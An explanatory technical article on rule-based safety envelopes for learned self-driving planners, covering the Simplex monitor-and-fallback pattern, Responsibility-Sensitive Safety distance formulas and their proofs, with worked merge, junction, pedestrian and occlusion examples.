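# Rule-Based Safety Envelopes Around Learned Driving Planners

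## Learned planners and what a safety envelope does

In automated driving, a safety envelope, or guardrail, is a set of explicit limits that a planned movement must satisfy before the car carries it out. These limits matter because many self-driving systems now plan with a neural network, which learns from recordings of human drivers or from trial and error in a simulator rather than following rules that someone wrote down. The envelope may be a formula for the smallest acceptable gap, a program that tests each plan for collisions, or a second set of sensors that must also show a clear road.

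### One merge, from sensors to steering

A car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) in a motorway lane that is about to end. A van is 20 metres behind it in the lane to the left, travelling at 30 metres per second. The car has to merge either in front of the van or after the van has passed. If the car pulls across and neither vehicle changes speed, the gap closes in four seconds.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, divides a self-driving car's work into sensing, planning and acting. Sensing turns camera, radar and laser measurements into a description of the surroundings, such as a van in the left lane, 20 metres back and travelling at 30 metres per second. The planner, also called the driving policy, decides whether to go first or give way, and produces a trajectory,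 which is a sequence of positions and speeds over the next few seconds. Acting, or control, converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats a fraction of a second later with new measurements, so a merge consists of many short plans, each of which may differ from the one before.

In a modular pipeline, engineers build perception, prediction, planning and control as separate programs. They can test each one alone and read what passes between them, such as a list of objects, a map or a predicted path for the van. But the planner receives only what the other programs pass to it. If the van's driver flashes the headlights to offer the gap and the object list has no field for headlights, the planner never receives that signal. An end-to-end system instead uses one trained network, or several trained jointly, to map sensor data to a trajectory or directly to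 control commands. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), General Motors' director of onboard autonomy, says that modular systems need less data and are easier to validate, while end-to-end systems handle new places and unusual events better. Agarwal is presenting a company's view and goes on to recommend its own mixture of the two, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an academic survey, describes much the same tradeoff.

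Many systems called "end-to-end" still keep internal maps and object lists, as Guan and colleagues point out. They are called end-to-end because every part is trained for the final driving behaviour. Most research systems now also output a trajectory instead of a steering angle. This matters for safety envelopes because a program can compare a trajectory with the road edge and another vehicle's likely path before the car follows it. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, a 2026 paper, argues that end-to-end learning is displacing the modular pipeline as the industry's main strategy.

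### How a planner learns

Imitation learning starts from recordings of people driving. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, used 300 hours of it from Palo Alto and San Francisco. For each recorded moment their network put out a trajectory, and the training procedure adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to shrink this quantity:

L = Σₜ |pₜ − p̂ₜ| + α|kₜ| + β|jₜ|

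pₜ is the position and heading that the network predicts for time t, and p̂ₜ is the position and heading of the human driver's car at that time. The other two terms penalise sharp curvature (k) and jerk (j), the rate at which acceleration changes; α and β set their importance. The formula has no term for vans or collisions, so the network avoids them only to the extent that the human drivers did and it learned to do the same. This planner received a ready-made list of objects and a map, so a learned planner can be part of an otherwise modular pipeline.

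Good drivers rarely get into trouble, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of getting out of it. A planner that drifts slightly off the human path enters a situation a little less like its training data, makes a somewhat larger error there, and drifts further. An imitation planner can also learn the wrong cue, which researchers call causal confusion. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites one such planner whose score in simulated driving fell by nearly ten points when it received extra information about the car's own motion. A plausible reason is that a car that is already braking usually keeps braking, so a network can match the recordings by continuing the current motion, whatever is on the road.

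In reinforcement learning, the planner drives in a simulator and receives a numerical reward based on the results of its actions. Training adjusts its weights to favour actions that earn more reward. This requires closed-loop simulation, in which the planner's actions change what happens next, unlike in a replay of a fixed recording. The reward often consists of hand-written terms for things like progress, and *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) names two systems, CaRL and GIGAFlow, that train this way without human demonstrations. Hand-written rules can therefore influence a learned planner during training, but only through the reward, so a collision penalty makes collisions rarer without ruling them out.

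Canevaro and colleagues, most of them at Mercedes-Benz, compared imitation and reinforcement learning on the same small network. Their reward was highest when the simulated car matched the human driver's position and speed at that moment, and it fell exponentially with distance. They tested the network on nuPlan, a benchmark that draws on more than 1,500 hours of real driving, in the version where other vehicles react to the car. Plain imitation scored 32 and the reinforcement-trained network scored 87. This gap slightly overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning, because more elaborate imitation planners scored 77 to 83 on the same test. The reinforcement-trained network also still made mistakes, such as braking late and failing to take gaps that it should have taken.

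### Why the weights do not reveal the behaviour

After training, the planner is a long list of numbers. The Mercedes-Benz network counts as small and has about 2.3 million of them, and no single one corresponds to giving way to vans. Engineers can run the network on a situation and look at the output, but that settles one situation. A proof would have to settle a whole region of them. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the task in one line:

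for all x in X, ψ(f(x))

For the merge, f is the planner, X is every combination of gap, speed and road shape that might occur, and ψ is the property that the trajectory stays clear of the van. For small networks, verification tools can prove that ψ holds over X. They compute an outer bound on the network's possible outputs over X and check that it contains no dangerous ones. The bound gets looser as the network grows, and eventually the proof fails only because the bound includes dangerous outputs that the network would never produce. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, put the practical limit at a few hundred neurons, whereas planners often contain millions. They take a fixed plan from the planner and verify only a second network, of at most 100 neurons, that steers the robot along that plan.

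Writing ψ is another difficulty besides size. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, observe that safety requirements concern objects and the distances between them, whereas a camera-based network takes in pixels. Nobody has a definition of "van" in pixels that a proof could use.

That leaves testing, which covers rare situations least. For *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of routes in the driving simulator CARLA. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but one contained something new, such as an animal crossing where the models had previously encountered only pedestrians. On the routes with something new, the success rate of seven learned driving models fell by an average of 22.8%. In one case, the model TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road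 but planned to continue at full speed. *Fail2Drive* does not claim that these simulator results transfer directly to real roads, but the TransFuser++ case shows that a model can plan badly even when its perception is correct.

### A complex component proposes, a simple one checks

Long before neural networks drove cars, control engineers had to use components they could not verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains their solution with a sorting example. One program sorts slowly but has been proved correct, while another is fast but too complicated to verify. The fast program runs under a guard that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A single pass through the list then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program overruns its time, the slow program sorts the list instead.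 The output is therefore correct whatever is wrong with the fast program. Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity".

The Simplex architecture applies this to machines that move. It was first developed for factories where people were afraid to update the software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, noted that the standard protection, running identical copies on several computers and taking a majority vote, does not protect against a design error, because every copy contains it. Voting also blocks improvement. If a minority of the computers are upgraded, the others outvote them, and if a majority are upgraded, any bug in the new software takes over the system. So they put a trusted controller beside the new one and monitored the machine itself. In their demonstration, a computer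 balanced an upright pendulum while members of the audience rewrote the control software and inserted any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies the Simplex pattern to neural networks. It lists three parts: a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In a car, these are the planner, the fallback and the checker. The checker accepts or rejects a proposed trajectory by stated rules. The fallback is the trajectory or subsystem that takes over after a rejection.

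The switching rule is less obvious than in sorting, because no quick test shows whether a steering command is correct. Sha tests for recoverability instead. The monitor rejects a command if the resulting state might lie outside the region in which the system remains stable, and otherwise accepts it. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, derived from the older 747, can handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also allows the unverified part to be a human pilot. One example it gives of a fallback is the fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

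The pattern is somewhat less rigorous on a road. A pendulum obeys known equations, so an engineer can calculate in advance from which angles the simple controller will recover it, but no such equations cover the van's driver. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, call this reliance on advance knowledge a "closed world assumption" and try to relax it. They add that stopping, the natural fallback for a factory machine, can be dangerous in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel, so a car's fallback must be able to do some driving. Nesti and colleagues lacked such equations for a small rover, so they set explicit limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles instead.

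### Where the limits can act on the merge

If the planner proposes to pull out in front of the van now, an envelope can act on the distance rules, the trajectory or the perceived scene.

A distance rule calculates the minimum gap between two vehicles from their speeds and assumptions about reaction time and braking. If the actual gap is smaller than the minimum, the car may not change lanes, however smooth the proposed trajectory looks. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a rule set of this kind.

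A trajectory check steps through the proposal itself, comparing the car's position at each moment with the van's predicted position. Here it finds that the two overlap after four seconds and rejects the proposal. The fallback might then have the car brake in its own lane and move in behind the van. Vitelli and colleagues put a rule-based layer of this kind behind their imitation planner.

Both checks rely on the same perception data, in this case a van at 20 metres moving at 30 metres per second. If perception misses the van, a dangerous merge passes both checks because there is no gap to measure and no path to collide with. Limits on the perceived scene address this with a separate perception channel, which has its own sensors and builds its own picture of the surroundings. A radar channel, for example, might detect the van when the cameras do not. But adding channels also raises the chance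 that one of them reports a ghost, a van that is not there, and braking hard for a ghost endangers the traffic behind.

### Faults, bad decisions and how often they happen

If the planner's computer crashes during a lane change, hardware or software has failed. Functional safety, covered in the car industry by the standard ISO 26262, deals with preventing such failures. But a car can also pull out in front of a van when every chip and line of code works as intended. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues classify this as a problem of nominal safety, which concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when its hardware and software run without error. The distinction is especially clear with a learned planner. After a bad merge, there may be no faulty line of code to find, because the network computed exactly what its weights imply.

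A perception system can fail even when nothing in it is broken, as when a camera network overlooks a white van against a bright sky. Törngren and colleagues list such performance limitations as a source of danger separate from hardware faults, design faults and the behaviour of other road users. An envelope chiefly addresses bad decisions and performance limits, but it also needs functional safety of its own, because a checker can't reject anything after it crashes. Nesti and colleagues therefore run the neural network under one operating system and the monitor and safe controller under another, with strict isolation between them, so that the monitor keeps running if the network's side hangs or suffers a cyberattack.

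Engineers measure how safe each of these parts is by its mean time between failures (MTBF), the average number of operating hours between two failures of a given type. They have to specify the type because needless braking, overlooked vans and fatal crashes occur at very different rates. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the MTBF is 1/λ and the probability of operating for t hours without a failure is R(t) = e^(−λt). *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides based on Sha's work, describes this as the most common reliability function.

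Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and propose that society will expect machines to be a thousand times better, with an MTBF of a billion hours. The factor of a thousand is their judgement, modelled on air bags and aviation. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. Even driving that far without a failure would be weak evidence. Under the constant-rate formula, a car with an MTBF of exactly a billion hours has a 37% chance of doing so, so the result would not clearly distinguish it from a car that never fails. Over three billion hours, that chance falls to 5%. The constant rate is also an idealisation, because a planner's real failure rate will vary with the weather, the city and the software version. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold that changing even one line of the planning code resets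 the count of miles to zero.

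## The safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

No rule can keep a car out of every accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway with other vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves into the car, it cannot avoid a collision. Forbidding the car from ever being surrounded would prevent this, but the car would then have to stay parked.

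Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), introduced in 2017, sets a weaker goal than zero accidents: a self-driving car may be in a crash but must never cause one. The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, the law of compensation for harm, under which people must take reasonable care not to injure others. Courts usually work out what was reasonable after an accident, whereas RSS turns one interpretation of this duty into formulas that a car can check while it drives. The formulas follow common sense rather than legal blame. If another driver runs a red light and the self-driving car has a green light but also has time to stop, the self-driving car must stop, or it shares the responsibility.

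Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the model to be sound, meaning that whenever the self-driving car is not responsible under the model, a sensible person would agree. A model in which the car is responsible for every crash would meet this requirement, so the model also has to be useful, meaning that it leaves room for normal, fairly assertive driving. The car must also be able to verify its compliance quickly. This is difficult because a harmless-looking move can lead to a crash much later, and no computer can simulate everything the surrounding drivers might do until then.

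The starting point is a set of rules that a driving instructor might give. In Mobileye's current version there are five:

1. Stay far enough behind the car in front to avoid running into it.
2. When changing lanes, leave the vehicles already there enough room.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give, not something to take. A green light does not entitle a car to hit one that is stuck in the junction.
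4. Be careful where the view is limited, for example where a parked car might hide a child.
5. Avoid a crash whenever this is possible without causing another.

An early version of the 2017 paper listed only the first four rules. The rule about the car in front has the simplest mathematics, and the others reuse its method.

### Deriving the distance from the worst case

When two cars drive in the same direction in one lane, RSS defines the gap between them as safe if the rear car can avoid a collision even under three unfavorable conditions together. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules allow for. The rear car is accelerating at that moment and keeps accelerating throughout its response time, the delay before its brakes take effect. It then brakes only at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops.

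The formula adds up the distances. Let v be the rear car's speed and u the front car's. During the response time ρ, the rear car covers vρ, plus ½aρ² because it is accelerating at its maximum rate a. By then its speed has risen to v + aρ. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate b from speed s needs a distance of s²/2b to stop, so the rear car covers another (v + aρ)²/2b. The front car also keeps moving while it brakes, which helps. At its hardest braking rate, B, it covers u²/2B. The smallest safe gap, from the rear car's front bumper to the front car's rear bumper, is the difference between the two totals:

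d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

If the result is negative, d is zero. This happens when the front car is much faster and pulls away even while braking.

The formula compares only the positions where the cars stop. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, works through the possible cases to check whether the cars could collide before then. As long as b is smaller than B, the front car loses speed faster than the rear car. Once the rear car is the faster of the two, it therefore stays faster until it stops, and the gap keeps shrinking until then. If the rear car starts out slower, the gap grows at first and may shrink later. In every case the gap is smallest at the beginning or the end, so checking those two moments is enough.

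Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² and brakes at no less than 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 12.75 metres during its response time and reaches 26 m/s. It then needs 84.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops in about 39 metres. The smallest safe gap is therefore about 58 metres. The table shows how this gap changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

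| Changed assumption | Rear car: response (m) | Rear car: braking (m) | Front car: braking (m) | Smallest safe gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 84.5 | 39.1 | 58.2 |
| Response time of 0.3 s | 7.6 | 81.9 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 12.8 | 56.3 | 39.1 | 30.0 |
| Front car stops instantly | 12.8 | 84.5 | 0 | 97.3 |

The gap depends much more on braking than on reaction time. A rear car that can count on braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4 needs only about half the distance. In the last row, B is infinite, which means assuming the front car could stop instantly. This would be the most cautious choice, but the rear car would have to stay nearly four seconds behind, and on a busy motorway other drivers would soon fill that space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, which may differ for human and robotic drivers and for dry and icy roads.

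Mobileye presents the formula as a more exact replacement for the two-second rule that human drivers learn. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, one of Hasuo's example values, the formula and the rule give almost the same distance at 25 m/s, where two seconds is 50 metres. But braking distances grow with the square of the speed. With the same values, the formula gives 11 metres at 10 m/s, or about one second, and 92 metres at 35 m/s, or 2.6 seconds.

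The formula differs more sharply from automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars have. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) describes these systems as acting on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed. If a car travels at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s, a system that brakes at a time to collision of two seconds does nothing until the gap is two centimetres, because the gap shrinks by only one centimetre per second. RSS instead allows for the front car braking, and with the values of the first example it requires a gap of about 14 metres.

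When two vehicles are moving towards each other, neither is the front or rear car, so RSS adds their stopping distances instead of subtracting one from the other. Each stopping distance includes the distance the car covers during its response time. Two cars that meet on a narrow road at 10 m/s each and both brake at 4 m/s² need about 41 metres. When one car is on the wrong side of the road, it has to brake harder than the other. A driver who stops at a safe distance behind a parked car is not to blame if that car suddenly reverses into them.

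### What the car must do when the gap is too small

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous once the gap is smaller than d. On a road with several lanes, the sideways distance must also be too small. A dangerous situation is not a violation in itself, since another driver may have caused it. Whether a car violates the rules depends on how it reacts, and the required reaction is called the proper response.

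During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The front car only has to avoid braking harder than B. This limit is the hardest braking that other drivers should reasonably have to expect, which is not necessarily the hardest the car can physically manage. A driver who exceeds it in a dangerous situation becomes responsible for the resulting crash. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses these definitions, except that oncoming cars must keep braking until they stop.

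The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction, meaning that the same argument applies again to each new stretch of the drive:

1. Start at a moment when the gap is safe, for instance when both cars are parked well apart.
2. While the gap stays safe, the cars cannot touch, because the gap would have to become unsafe first.
3. Suppose that it does. At the moment it crosses the limit, it is exactly d, and the proper response begins. Since d is the distance that this response needs in the worst case, the cars do not touch during it.
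4. The response ends either with a safe gap or with both cars standing still, not having touched. If they are standing still, the rear car waits until the front car has moved far enough away. In both cases the gap is safe again, and the argument returns to step 2.

A drive of any length consists of such rounds, and no round contains a collision. The rear car can take its response time again in each round because each dangerous stretch begins with a gap of d.

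Hasuo regards it as crucial that RSS replaces a question about the future with a condition that the car can check now. The proof doesn't refer to the planner, so the planner may be a neural network with millions of weights. While the gap is safe, it may choose any acceleration within the assumed limits. In the terms of the Simplex architecture, the distance test is the checker and the proper response is the fallback. Hasuo makes this connection, as does *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), in which the planner gets control back once the gap is safe by a comfortable margin. The distance d marks the edge of the region from which the fallback can still recover, and the limit B is used in place of equations for the driver in front, which are not available.

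The braking rate in the fallback can vary over time. *Vision Zero* proposes RSS as an aid for human drivers, for whom sudden braking without warning could be dangerous. It therefore allows any braking profile, a function that gives the car's speed at each moment until it stops. One such profile increases the braking force gradually, so braking has to begin earlier. The safe distance is then the gap at which both cars, each following its own profile, stop without touching, and the same inductive proof applies.

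### Why the car can treat each neighbour separately

The proof so far covers only two cars. To handle motorway traffic, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use what they call a star-shape calculation, in which the car works out its proper response to each other vehicle as if the rest were not there. With twenty vehicles nearby, it makes twenty small calculations and does not have to consider the combinations of what the drivers might do.

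This works only if the twenty answers are compatible. Each vehicle ahead can require the car to brake at some minimum rate, and a car that meets the strictest of these requirements also meets the others. A vehicle behind only requires the car to brake no harder than B. With the values of the first example, a car that is too close to a lorry ahead and has a van close behind must brake at between 4 and 8 m/s². Such a range always exists because b is smaller than B.

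RSS makes the rear driver solely responsible for keeping a safe distance. It does not require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because a car between a lorry ahead and a fast van behind could then have to brake and accelerate at the same time. The car would have to choose between the two duties, and the proof for pairs of vehicles would no longer cover it. A planner may still speed up for the van if the road ahead is clear. Even the evasive manoeuvres under the fifth rule must stay within the limits that RSS sets for the car with respect to every other vehicle.

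### A computer-checked proof

Hasuo noted in 2022 that the existing RSS proofs were written for human readers, who can overlook mistakes, especially in proofs about complicated traffic situations. He recommended interactive theorem provers, programs that check each step of a proof with a person's guidance. His example was KeYmaera X, which is designed for systems in which a computer makes decisions at intervals and physical motion continues between them. In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), Strauss and Mitsch used KeYmaera X to verify the distance rule.

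The model contains two cars in one lane, driving in the same direction or towards each other. The control program compares the gap with the safe distance at intervals no longer than the response time. If the gap is safe, each car may brake or accelerate at any rate up to its limits. If not, both cars must follow the proper response. The equations of motion then determine where the cars are at the next decision. The model does not fix the accelerations or any of the parameter values, so a proof about it covers every planner and every set of values within the stated bounds.

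Strauss and Mitsch proved that the cars never collide. The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every decision. When both cars drive in the same direction, with the rear car at position x and the front car at position y, the invariant is that

x + v²/2b ≤ y + u²/2B

In words, if both cars braked now, the rear car would stop behind the point where the front car stops. The rest is algebra, which a computer can in principle do alone. In practice that would have taken unreasonably long, so Strauss and Mitsch had to split the problem into smaller lemmas by hand.

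They also proved that the distance is the smallest possible. If the cars start even slightly closer together than d, some sequence of permitted actions ends in a crash. This matters for any complaint that RSS keeps cars too far apart, because it means that no cleverer formula can shorten the gap under the same assumptions. Somebody has to assume faster reactions, better brakes behind or weaker braking ahead. (The formula printed in their paper lacks the ρ² in the acceleration term. This is presumably a misprint, since without it the safety proof and the minimality proof could both be correct only for a response time of exactly one second.)

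A proof about a model does not automatically apply to the software in a car. Strauss and Mitsch partly addressed this problem by turning the model into a program. They replaced its open choices with fixed ones, such as always accelerating as hard as the rule permits, and showed for this example that the fixed choices stay within what they had verified. They then translated the result into Python using rules that they proved preserve safety. That proof does not account for the computer's rounding errors, which they say interval arithmetic could handle.

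Strauss and Mitsch tested the code in simulation, using a monitor derived from the model to compare each step of the drive with what the model permits. In one test, they gave the rear car a deliberately faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun the proper response. The monitor raised an alarm at that step. Switching to the proper response then would have prevented the crash, but the faulty controller remained in charge and the rear car hit the front car. In another test, two cars accelerated towards each other and then braked. They stopped much closer together with a response time of 1 than with one of 6, as the formula suggests. The first test is more informative because it shows that a single late decision is enough to lose the guarantee, and that a monitor can detect it while there is still time to brake. But the simulated cars moved according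 to the model's own equations, which omit tyre friction and sideways movement. Strauss and Mitsch left the sideways case to future work.

### What the theorem assumes

For a single pair of cars, the theorem guarantees that the rear car will not hit the front car if the gap is safe at the start, the rear car always gives the proper response, and the front car never brakes harder than B. The theorem does not protect a car from a driver behind who follows too closely. That protection requires everyone to take part. If all cars on a road with a common lane layout respond properly at all times, there are no collisions between them, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia".

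Hasuo's example of an event outside the theorem is a comet that hits the front car and stops it dead. A more likely example is a front car that runs into a stationary lorry. It stops in far less than the 39 metres assumed in the worked example, and a car following at 58 metres may not be able to stop in time. The following car could therefore crash even if it responded properly, although RSS would not hold it responsible.

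The condition that b is smaller than B is easy to overlook because it appears in the proof and not in the formula. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a joint project with Mobileye's parent company Intel, examines what happens when the condition doesn't hold. Suppose that a car with good brakes (8 m/s²) travels at 35 m/s behind a vehicle with poor brakes (4 m/s²) travelling at 25 m/s, with the response time and acceleration limit of the first example. The formula gives a safe gap of about 21 metres, but the car needs about 27, because it remains the faster of the two for more than three seconds after it begins to brake. With a 21-metre gap, the calculation has the car pass through the vehicle in front and then stop behind it. Koopman and colleagues propose also calculating the distance needed midway through braking, and using the larger of the two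 results. An engineer could run into this problem by trying to shorten the gap behind a heavy lorry because lorries brake badly.

The theorem also requires the rear car to begin braking within the response time and to decelerate at b or more throughout. Koopman and colleagues list wet, worn and overheated brakes among the reasons it might fail to reach b. If the car in the first example follows at exactly 58 metres and its brakes achieve 3 m/s² instead of 4, then in the worst case it hits the stationary front car at 13 m/s, or 47 km/h.

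Finally, RSS assumes that the car has accurate measurements of the gap and both speeds, and that its hardware and software work. An error of 1 m/s in the front car's measured speed changes the required gap in the first example by about three metres, which a modest safety margin can cover, but no margin helps if the perception system fails to detect the front car.

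## Cutting in, right of way and hidden road users

The distance rule and its proof cover two cars in one lane. Real driving also involves lane changes, junctions, car parks and pedestrians. RSS handles these in the same way, by defining a safe distance, identifying the moment it is lost, and prescribing a response.

### Measuring distance sideways

Real lanes bend and change width, so "ahead" and "beside" need definitions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a lane by its centre line. A car's longitudinal position is its distance along this line, and its lateral position is its offset from the line as a fraction of lane width, from −½ at one edge to ½ at the other. Where a lane widens, a car that follows the edge gets further from the centre in metres, but its lateral position stays at ½, so under RSS it isn't moving sideways. These coordinates turn a winding road into a straight one,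 and the following-distance formula still applies.

The safe sideways distance also comes from a worst case. During the response time ρ, two neighbouring cars accelerate towards each other at the maximum lateral rate a. Each then brakes sideways at a rate b until it is only moving forwards. If the cars start with sideways speeds s and r towards each other, the smallest safe distance between their sides is

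d = μ + [sρ + ½aρ² + (s + aρ)²/2b] + [rρ + ½aρ² + (r + aρ)²/2b]

Each bracket is the sideways distance that one car covers, and μ is a small margin. Suppose ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 0.2 m/s², b is 0.8 m/s² and μ is 10 centimetres. Two cars driving straight ahead then need 16 centimetres between them. If one is moving towards the other at 1 m/s to change lanes, they need 1.4 metres.

The margin μ also keeps small wobbles towards a neighbour from counting as movements, since no car keeps its sideways speed at exactly zero. RSS treats the sideways speed as zero if the car returns to its present lateral position before straying more than μ/2 from it. This depends on what the car does next, so a car on the road has to estimate it, although an analyst with a recording can apply the definition exactly.

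Two cars can collide only if they are close both longitudinally and laterally, so a situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. Without this condition, overtaking a lorry in the next lane would always be dangerous, because the longitudinal gap disappears as the vehicles draw level. The response depends on which distance became unsafe last. For cars side by side this is the lateral distance, and they must stop moving towards each other. For cars in a line it is the longitudinal distance, and the rear car must brake. The other distance may have been unsafe for minutes, but the one that became unsafe last was safe a moment earlier, so the cars still have just enough room to respond in that direction.

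### Who is responsible for a cut-in

In the earlier merge, the car is travelling at 25 m/s and the van is 20 metres behind it in the next lane at 30 m/s. With the values from the first following-distance example, the van needs a gap of about 96 metres. The longitudinal distance is therefore unsafe before the merge begins, but this does not matter while the car stays in its lane. When the car pulls out, the lateral distance becomes unsafe too, and the car must stop moving across. The van is already driving straight, so its driver only has to avoid moving towards the car. If they collide because the car keeps moving across, the car is responsible.

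If the van is 120 metres behind, the car can finish the merge while the longitudinal distance is still safe. The situation becomes dangerous only when the van has closed the gap to 96 metres. The van's driver must then brake, and is responsible for the crash if they fail to. A permitted merge can therefore force someone else to slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want this, because a car that changed lanes only when it would disturb no one else would block traffic.

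The order in which the distances become unsafe also determines who is to blame when oncoming cars crash. In Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a driver who pulls out to overtake when an oncoming car is already too close must return to the correct lane, and is to blame if the cars crash. If the driver pulls out much earlier and neither car brakes as they approach, both drivers are responsible, since the oncoming driver also had time to react.

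That document takes its cases from 37 crash types listed by the US road safety agency, NHTSA, which together represent about 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes. It leaves out the types that involve only one vehicle, such as loss of control. It aims to show that RSS assigns blame as a person would. Mobileye argues this from the definitions and relies on its own judgement of whether the results match common sense, without comparing them with court decisions or drivers' opinions.

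### Right of way

Lane coordinates are misleading at a junction. In the main road's coordinates, a car approaching on a side road is moving sideways at full speed, so traffic on the main road would have to brake even for a driver who is about to stop at a stop sign. RSS solves this by giving one route priority. The distance between two cars is then safe if the car without priority can still stop before it enters the other route.

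Once that car can no longer stop in time, safety depends less on its priority than on which car is nearer to the crossing point. The nearer car counts as the front car, and the distance is safe if the other car can stop behind it. If it cannot, the distance is safe only if the two cars cannot reach the crossing point at the same time. When a driver's route is unclear, the self-driving car has to check every route the driver might take.

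The rule "right of way is given, not taken" means that a car with a green light must still stop for a car blocking the junction if it can. Suppose a driver runs a red light and gets stuck in the middle of a junction while a self-driving car approaches on green at 15 m/s. With the same response time, acceleration and braking as before, the self-driving car needs about 40 metres to stop. If it is 60 metres away when the other car blocks the junction, it must stop. If it is only 15 metres away, it cannot stop even by braking at 8 m/s², and the driver who ran the light is responsible.

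If the car with the green light fails to brake from 60 metres, it alone is to blame under the RSS definitions, even though the other driver ran a red light. Mobileye concedes that most people would blame both, but argues that a self-driving car is never blameless under RSS if a human judge would blame it. This holds when the self-driving car has the green light, but not when it enters the junction on red, because the same definitions then make it blameless. Something other than RSS therefore has to stop it from running red lights.

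### Car parks and pedestrians

The definitions still apply at the large roundabout around the Arc de Triomphe in Paris, which has routes but no clear lanes. For places with neither, such as car parks, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the fact that a car follows a circle if its speed and steering angle stay constant. They calculate all the arcs along which each car might brake to a stop, allowing for a limited change of steering during the response time. The distance is safe if both cars can brake without their paths meeting. It is also safe if one car can brake clear of the other even when the other drives on, in which case only the first has to brake. Each car brakes along its own arc, wherever the other car is, because having to steer away from each neighbour could require opposite movements when there are two.

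A standing pedestrian may set off in any direction. With a delay of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the pedestrian covers 50 centimetres before stopping, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, the same values give about 5 metres. (Both Mobileye documents say roughly 15 metres, which does not follow from the values they state.)

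Pedestrians have priority in a typical residential street, and drivers there must be ready for someone to step out. A car may drive as if pedestrians will stay where they are when they are on the pavement beside a fast road or have a red light at a crossing. If one steps out while the car can still stop, the car must stop.

### Road users the car cannot see

A narrow road bends around a wall, and a car can see only 10 metres of it. A fallen bicycle might be lying just out of sight, so the car must be able to stop within 10 metres. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², its highest safe speed v satisfies

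0.5v + v²/12 = 10

The solution is 8.4 m/s, or about 30 km/h. If the car might also accelerate at 2 m/s² during its response time, as RSS assumes in the worst case, the limit drops to 27 km/h. Under the original assumptions, doubling the sight distance to 20 metres raises the limit to only 46 km/h.

Hidden vehicles are harder to allow for when they are moving. A car leaving a side road beside a tall building could never pull out if it had to consider every possible speed, because a fast enough vehicle might always be approaching behind the building. RSS lets the car assume that hidden vehicles keep to a reasonable speed, which depends on the place and on who has priority. The car must also not drive unreasonably fast where others cannot see it.

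The vehicle in front can also block the view. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 10 m/s² would have to stay about 45 metres behind the vehicle in front to be safe from a stationary car hidden beyond it. Drivers often follow more closely than that. RSS therefore lets the car assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. If that driver instead swerves at the last moment, the following car may hit the stationary one, and neither is responsible under RSS. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and prove that such a crash cannot happen if everybody follows the rules.

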